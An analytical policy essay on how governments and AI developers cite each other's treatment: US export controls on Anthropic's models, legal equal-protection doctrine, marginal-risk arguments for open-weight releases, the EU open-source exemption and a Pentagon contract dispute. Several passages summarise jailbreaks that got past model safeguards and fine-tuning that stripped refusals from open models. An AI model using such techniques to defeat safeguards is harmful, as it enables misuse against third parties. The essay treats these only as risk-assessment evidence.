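Anthropic immediately objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do. Every other model Anthropic later tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including models made in China, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Security specialists made the same comparison in an open letter. These are claims about marginal risk, and they imply that withdrawing Fable mostly hurt defenders.

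The argument is convincing for what Amazon demonstrated but weaker for the capabilities a better jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is that model with more safeguards. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. An official could therefore accept his comparison and still worry that somebody would eventually bypass Fable's safeguards and use Mythos 5's full capabilities. Such comparisons can also backfire, because when Anthropic named GPT-5.5, it gave the government a reason to restrict that model as well.

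The marginal-risk claim does not seem to have succeeded by itself. If Commerce had accepted it, there would have been little need for a new filter or further commitments before Fable came back. Industry criticism may have made officials more eager to settle, but The Next Web notes that this is analysts' interpretation, not the official explanation.

Anthropic has since tried to make the comparison part of a common standard. It is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what the user can already do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. The first criterion has a moving baseline, like OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. As public models improve, the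 same jailbreak would get a lower score.

Other people made fairness claims, though often as questions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had sent or planned to send equivalent letters to other developers. They did not say how they wanted any inequality resolved, so Commerce could have satisfied them either by lifting the restrictions on Anthropic or by restricting other developers too.

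Five days later, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) questioned why OpenAI could update GPT-5.5-Cyber without similar trouble. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The White House did not respond. The scores suggest similar ability, but they don't measure who could use each model or how well its safeguards worked, which were the points in dispute over Fable.

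When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it asked for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". Anthropic had an obvious interest in equal treatment, having just lost its best product for nearly three weeks. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar before the order arrived. In an essay that month, which Rozenshtein quotes, he proposed letting the government block unacceptably dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He may have been thinking of Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon, but the power he proposed could be used against Anthropic too.

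OpenAI objected to the process itself, writing that this sort of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. That objection would apply equally if every company faced the same process, so it is not a parity claim. OpenAI also had little reason to ask for Anthropic's treatment, which was harsher at the time. It asked instead for a repeatable process for future releases. The executive order may preserve part of what OpenAI disliked, because it has companies and the government choose early users together.

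### Did one restriction lead to the next?

No official appears to have said publicly that the government restricted OpenAI because it had restricted Anthropic, but observers drew that connection. The Information described a "new normal" for AI companies after the government's clash with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was "no longer being singled out".

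A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was what happened with models "of that caliber" (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On this simpler account, officials applied one standard to two similar models and would have restricted GPT-5.6 even if Anthropic had never released anything, so the restriction would not be an equality slope.

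The dates give some support to the simpler explanation. OpenAI was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, and Trump had signed his order on vetting before either company ran into trouble. OpenAI's published results also broadly matched the source's description. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself in tests on two browsers.

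But the terms seem to have become stricter in June. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. On 15 June Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Legislators and journalists then asked why Anthropic was being treated differently. On 24 June Altman told staff about the limited release.

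This sequence would fit either an equality slope toward restriction or officials learning from experience. Officials had just seen outside researchers get past safeguards that Anthropic considered its strongest, so they had good reason to check OpenAI's more carefully, whether or not anyone had complained about unfairness. According to one of Axios' sources, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The request to OpenAI was not an export control, so it does not contradict the earlier report. Telling the two explanations apart would require internal records in which officials discussed the complaints about Anthropic's treatment.

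The administration's relations with each company help explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and the company was challenging the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios, in *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), that the solution might be a change of attitude at the company. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

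Hostility toward Anthropic does not explain why the government restricted OpenAI too. The different forms of the restrictions can also be explained by release timing. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so it could start with fewer customers. Fable was already in public use, and the former White House AI czar David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw it. If that is accurate, the government asked Anthropic to act before imposing the restriction.

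Lobbying is harder to assess because both companies did a lot of it. Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before the limited launch, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Anthropic's senior technical staff were scheduled to meet with Commerce three days after the order. These contacts could have sped up both releases without either company mentioning its rival.

### Did clearing one company help the other?

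In June, before Commerce freed Fable, Altman told staff that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks" after the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, so OpenAI was on schedule. The government's own testing body had examined the model in the meantime. The launch came eight days after Fable returned, which could suggest that clearing Anthropic made it harder to hold OpenAI back, but the published accounts do not show OpenAI citing Fable's return as a reason for its own clearance.

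It is at least as plausible that influence runs in the opposite direction, and that extending a restriction to more companies can create pressure to end it. People may accept a restriction on one company as a response to that company's conduct but object when it starts to look like a general policy. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back, he warned that the country departed from a "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Commerce lifted the restriction on Fable within days of this backlash, but it had already been negotiating with Anthropic for two weeks, so the timing is only weak evidence that the backlash had an effect.

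### What the law gives a company that wants its rival's treatment

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers companies as well as people, and it binds federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment. But for most economic regulation, courts apply rational-basis review, which requires only that the difference in treatment be rationally related to some legitimate purpose. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), operators of satellite television systems complained that they needed a local franchise to serve separately owned buildings, while systems serving buildings under common ownership did not. The Supreme Court upheld the distinction. It held that a challenger must rule out every conceivable justification, regardless of which one the lawmakers had in mind.

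Anthropic would struggle under that test. The government could probably meet it by pointing to the Amazon report, if it had no comparable report about an OpenAI model. Evidence that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws would show that the distinction was unwise, but not that it was irrational.

A company that thinks the government has singled it out can bring a "class of one" claim. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), Grace Olech wanted a connection to the village water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. She said the village was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case proceed. It held that one person can bring such a claim if the government intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

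Anthropic's position looks a little like Olech's because its relations with the administration are strained, but AI models are harder to compare than water connections. Anthropic would have to show that a rival's model was similar in every relevant respect, including its safeguards and how the rival responded to warnings. Hegseth's remarks might be evidence of ill will, but the order came from Commerce, and ill will does not remove an existing rational basis.

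The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), which barred such claims by public employees. The Court reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgement, so we should expect unequal results. Its example was a police officer who tickets one speeding driver while others go past. The government would probably make the same argument about a national security decision on a particular model.

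Administrative law would help more, where it applies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, and an agency that treats similar cases differently has to explain why. In Melody Music v. FCC (1965), the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a radio station's licence because its owners had helped rig television quiz shows. But it had renewed licences for NBC, which had broadcast such shows. A federal appeals court sent the case back, ruling that the commission had to explain why the differences between the two mattered under the law it was applying.

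That rule would let Anthropic ask for reasons instead of disproving every reason the government might imagine. But if Anthropic won, it would usually get only a new decision, in which the agency could explain the restriction better, lift it, or restrict Anthropic's rival as well.

A more basic obstacle for Anthropic would be that the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the June order, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims and may be able to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, but it can't rely on an agency's ordinary duty to explain unequal treatment.

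A challenge to the government's authority may therefore be more promising than a demand for equality. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that letting people use a model over the internet is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that argument fairly strong, because users receive answers but not the model's parameters or source code. It also notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied its order to foreign nationals from all countries. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible but doubts that remote use clearly counts as an export. If Legion's argument succeeded, Anthropic would benefit without having to show that Fable is comparable to GPT-5.5.

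### Why weak equality rules weaken the slope

Volokh argues that equality slopes are less likely when courts defer to the distinctions governments draw. If judges accept almost any reason for treating two parties differently, a government can give one party permission without much risk that a court will extend it to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official assigns a value of 4 to clearing only Anthropic, 0 to clearing neither company and −6 to clearing both. If *q* is the chance that a court would extend the permission to OpenAI, the expected value of clearing Anthropic is 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. The official should clear Anthropic only if *q* is below 40%. Under a strict equality rule with *q* at 60%, the expected value is −2, so neither company gets permission. Under a deferential rule with *q* at 5%, it is 3.5, so Anthropic gets permission and OpenAI probably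 doesn't.

Deference also makes it easier to start with a restriction on one company, because officials needn't fear that a court will make them choose between restricting every company and restricting none. A government with a grievance against one developer might welcome that freedom. Critics of the June restrictions had this in mind when they warned that an informal system without published criteria or appeals could lead to discrimination, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

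Weak equality rules affect only what courts will do. Legislators and officials can still dislike unequal treatment and press for the same rules for everyone, as group 2 does in the voucher example. The four House members did not need a legal right to equality to ask Lutnick about unequal treatment.

### When participation is voluntary

A formally voluntary arrangement makes a legal claim even harder. If OpenAI agreed to a limited preview, there may be no government decision for a court to overturn, and the June executive order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. OpenAI would have to show that the request was really a threat. Courts sometimes allow such claims to proceed. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a state official for allegedly pressuring insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. But OpenAI described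 its cooperation as the best route to a wider release, which would make coercion difficult to prove.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it knew that two weeks earlier the government had in effect taken a competitor's best models off the market after what officials described as a refusal to cooperate. Even if officials never mention that example, it could lead companies to accept similar terms out of fear of the consequences rather than a wish for equal treatment.

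Voluntary terms are also harder to compare than licensing conditions. With published licensing criteria, a company could show that it met the same conditions as a rival. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests whose results the government shares with developers only "as appropriate". The rest is negotiated privately, and each company may offer different commitments. A company that suspects its rival got better terms may not know what the rival offered or whether the government considers their models similar.

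## Open-weight releases that cite models already available

Developers who publish a model's weights often defend the decision by pointing to closed models. They argue that their model is no better at a certain dangerous task than a closed model already on sale, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could use the closed one instead, and publishing the weights adds little risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers could switch, because two models with the same test scores can differ greatly in what a criminal can get out of them.

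The argument took its current form in 2024, when *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how much of the risk exists without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. An argument that only cites models already available skips most of these steps. Kapoor and colleagues also found the research of the time insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models, which is different from finding that the risk was low.

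The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in a 2024 report and explicitly counted closed models among the existing technologies in the baseline. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. But in the report's *Public Safety* chapter, the agency conceded that the protections available to closed models might matter a lot. If so, a closed model is less useful to an attacker than its abilities suggest.

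Recent papers still compare open-weight models with what is already available. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

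### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison with existing open models before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI asked. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could fine-tune (further train) gpt-oss-120b until it reached the company's High threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

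To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

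The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | 1 point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
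| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | worse | about level with all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | about level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | worse | not compared |

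The cyber training achieved little. On the hacking tasks, the original model had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but not for an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

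OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model added minimal risk over existing open models, and wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release it.

In this case o3 served mainly as a point of comparison. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a generally weaker model was probably below High too, whether or not anyone could buy access to o3. OpenAI was also selling a more dangerous product, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High for biology. Under the simple version of the argument, OpenAI could have published weights as capable as ChatGPT Agent, because that capability was already on sale, but it set itself a stricter test.

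The comparison with other open models is less exact. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, which probably exaggerates its lead over the others. Real attackers might also find better training data or tools than theirs. The researchers warned that developers should consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could gradually push open models to High or Critical without any large step. The same ratchet could operate under OpenAI's clause on careless rivals.

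### GLM-5.3 and a baseline few people could use

A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could no longer offer that reassurance about its new model. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

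Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to its figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

In these results, the open model was weaker than the closed one, which is one premise of the marginal-risk argument. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so an ordinary criminal could not use it instead. When Alex Stamos compared models in June, he pointed to ones the public could already use.

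Z.ai is not known to have argued that its own release was harmless because of Mythos 5. It acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", according to traeai's account, and gave the model to selected security partners first. The same account quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who called the release another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. His remark suggests a different baseline, the models that other developers will publish soon.

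Even if another developer will soon release an equally capable open model, releasing one now adds risk until then. Suppose attackers using a new open model would cause 10 units of harm a month, and another developer would have published an equally capable model in four months. The early release then adds 40 units of harm. If developers all expect equally capable models to come anyway, each may publish a little sooner, making these models available earlier than they otherwise would have been.

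A few months can be valuable to defenders. In April, about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, its first model with comparable abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the delay, and found that on narrow cyber tasks GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June, was about as good as a closed Anthropic model from February.

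GLM-5.3 looks like a large step compared with other open models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests and that its cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai built both models on the same base, so all the improvement came from later training.

That also shows the limits of testing a model on the day of its release. Wallace and colleagues had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.ai got a large improvement from a base model it had already used for a public release. An outsider would need a lot of money and skill to do the same with downloaded weights, but a developer who compares only the released version with its rivals may still underestimate what others can later build from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests setting triggers for new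 evaluations after release.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their simulated attempts, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, and acknowledged that it would help defenders too. Twelve days earlier, a US government assessment had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the worry about its ability doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

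### When a closed model is a fair comparison

Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can train it further to remove the refusals. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with Anthropic's closed models, where the company screens requests and can shut down accounts.

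Monitoring matters most in attacks that need many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers from a closed model, each attempt to trick it works 80% of the time, and the developer closes the account after the first failure. The chance of getting all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An open model with its refusals removed would give all ten. But if the attacker could freely open new accounts and continue from the same point, the closed model would be nearly as useful. Using the o3 version without refusals sets the closed baseline at its highest possible value, which is reasonable for a point of comparison but overstates what attackers can already get.

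Removing refusals requires some expertise, but only one person has to do it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Other users need only download one and pay for the hardware to run it. Running a large model can cost more than asking a closed service a few questions, so someone with a single request may still prefer the closed model. A group that makes millions of requests, or wants to keep its data private, is more likely to choose the open one.

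The right baseline therefore depends on the harm.

| Use | Fair baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few answers that closed models readily give | a closed model on general sale | owning the weights adds little |
| Hacking help that closed developers reserve for vetted users | another open model | most attackers can't use the closed one |
| A long or large operation | another open model | a closed developer could notice it and stop it |
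| Misuse that needs further training on harmful data | another open model | a closed developer controls who can retrain its model |
| Runaway automation of AI research | the leading companies' internal models | those companies have stronger models and more computing power |

The last row favours open developers. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that current open models are not capable enough to begin improving themselves, and that smaller labs lack the computing power to use them that way. The writer works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is stronger than a comparison with Mythos 5 is for hacking, because the danger of self-improvement comes from what a developer does with its own model and doesn't require public access.

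Even when another open model is the right baseline, the comparison holds only if that model is as easy to run and modify as the new one. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores don't account for. A model that runs on one computer could add risk even if a slightly more capable model that needs a rack of computers is already available.

### Why nobody can level down published weights

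In June, Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, which would also have settled any rival's complaint about unequal treatment. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can take the model offline. The government can punish the developer or order websites to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people who want either everyone or no one to be allowed to publish can no longer get "no one". Opponents of Volokh's voucher scheme could repeal it if they had the votes, but even a unanimous vote would not get back every copy of published weights. Those who dislike unequal treatment can either let other developers publish similar models or accept a permanent difference between the first developer and the rest.

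Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Suppose a closed model and an open model are equally capable, and for each there is a 10% chance that someone discovers a dangerous use after release that causes 5 units of harm a month. If the closed developer needs a month to withdraw its model, the expected harm is 0.5 units. If copies of the open model remain useful to attackers for two years, it is 12 units, a difference that comparing the models' capabilities on release day would miss.

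Because OpenAI could do so little after publishing the weights, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to existing capabilities. That makes sense if the baseline estimate of those capabilities is sound, since a release that adds nothing to them does no lasting harm. But irreversibility is an equally good reason to look at absolute risk, because nobody can undo the release if the baseline turns out to be wrong.

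Each open release also becomes a lasting baseline for the next. In June, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and CAISI compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model for cyber tasks. In August, Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with both. CAISI was only measuring ability, not giving anyone permission to publish, but a developer who wanted to claim that a model's marginal risk was small would have had a higher baseline to cite each month.

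The danger from a published model can decline if defenders use it to find and fix software flaws, because attackers will find fewer of them later. For biology, however, Dario Amodei worries in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years to build. An old open model is therefore a more lasting baseline for biology than for hacking.

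### The fairness case for open developers

After Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, reports emerged that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

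Smaller firms have the most at stake. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, as saying a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, accuses the leading companies of wanting to control access to a technology they call dangerous, and preferably to charge for it. Newsroom America cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

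The signatories' case is about American leadership, but a similar case is stronger for poorer countries. A university there could adapt an open model to a local language and run it without paying a foreign company for every request. It would also be safe from decisions in Washington, such as the June order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), an unsigned commentary, describes how Zhipu used that episode to promote its model, since no government can switch off a downloaded copy.

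Much of this is not strictly a fairness claim. A startup that depends on Kimi K3 would gain nothing if Anthropic had to withdraw Claude, and it would want the weights even if no closed model existed. Bedor's complaint about gatekeepers is closer to a fairness claim, because the complaint is that some companies decide what others may have. The signatories also make an unusual parity claim on behalf of defenders, who they say need models comparable to those attackers use.

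Large companies also have commercial reasons to support open weights. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips for running the models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out computing power. The startups' interests are still real, but the number of signatories is weak evidence that people outside the industry find unequal treatment offensive.

The fairness argument also has a gap. Large companies sell supervised access to their most capable models but have not published the weights, so an open developer who asks to publish equally capable weights is asking to do something those companies have not done. Equal treatment might only entitle the open developer to sell access on the same terms. Cheap access of that kind would be enough for many startups, but it would not help a hospital that must keep its records on its own computers, or a country that fears being cut off.

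In his response to the letter, Amodei rejects a ban on open weights and calls for the same mandatory safety testing of open and closed models, with less capable ones exempt. He agrees with the signatories that open weights expand access and strengthen competition, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He has a commercial interest of his own, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic wants to shield its closed models from competition.

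Applying the same test to open and closed models would probably not produce equal results. If evaluators take into account that safeguards can be removed, as Wallace and colleagues did, an open model will fail at a capability level where a closed one passes. Open developers could call that discrimination in practice. The best answer is that the test measures danger to third parties, and that a developer who chooses to publish weights also gives up the means of reducing that danger later.

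### The European Union's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

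The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Even if the weights are open, their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text used in training. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, which is above it.

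Closed developers have little basis for demanding the same exemption. Open-weight developers already give outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain when they publish the weights and architecture, and closed developers can't easily claim to do the same. Publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it safer, so it makes sense for the exemption to stop at systemic risk.

The distinction has held in law, but it covers fewer of the leading models as they grow, without any closed company having to win a fairness argument. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the threshold. The strongest open models were therefore outgrowing the exemption before the duties took effect in August 2025.

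The boundary could also move the other way. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission can change the computing threshold as technology develops. If it raised the threshold as the most advanced models improved, some open models that now need safety testing could regain the exemption without becoming any safer.

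## Government agencies and the military citing each other's adoption

A government bargaining with an AI supplier can cite the terms another supplier has accepted, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic in early 2026. Agencies can also cite each other, and one that has to justify buying a chatbot may find it easiest to name another that already uses one. Courts, states and police authorities have given such reasons, though few of these reasons have much to do with fairness.

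### The dispute over military use

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

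In a memo on the department's AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" language. They have 180 days to do it, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Dario Amodei had also told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out such surveillance. According to Security Management, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and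 called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request".

### "Many other vendors"

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI were negotiating with the department at the same time. In mid-February an official claimed that one of the three had agreed to the department's terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A source later identified the company that had agreed as xAI.

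Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

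Hegseth used other suppliers' conduct as an argument against Anthropic, but the comparison was weaker than he made it sound. The three rivals had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified systems. The "all lawful use" standard hardly matters there because people mostly want help with tasks like making slides, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It matters much more on classified systems, where Claude was then the only model and where, of the three rivals, only xAI had reportedly accepted the standard. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, according to Axios' sources, even if they had not raised them with Hegseth.

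Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

### Why the department would not make one exception

By one official's admission, the clash with Anthropic also helped the department set the tone for its talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Without those negotiations, an exception for Anthropic might have seemed to have little downside. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two restrictions had not affected a single government mission, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

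Suppose, with invented numbers, that the department loses 2 units of freedom for each supplier that has the exception, and that replacing Anthropic would be as bad as losing 5. If only Anthropic gets the exception, the department does better to grant it. If the other three suppliers then demand the same and the department can't refuse them, it loses 8 units in total, and replacing Anthropic would have been better. A buyer in this position, like the moderates in Volokh's voucher example, may do better to refuse a concession it could otherwise accept, because of the equality slope that could follow.

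Acceptance can spread too, and for simpler reasons. While Claude is the only model on the classified network, the department needs it and Anthropic can bargain. Each rival that signs makes Anthropic easier to replace, so the last company to hold out has the least bargaining power. If the department's loss from replacing Anthropic falls from 5 to 1, it has no reason to grant even one exception, which would mean a loss of 2.

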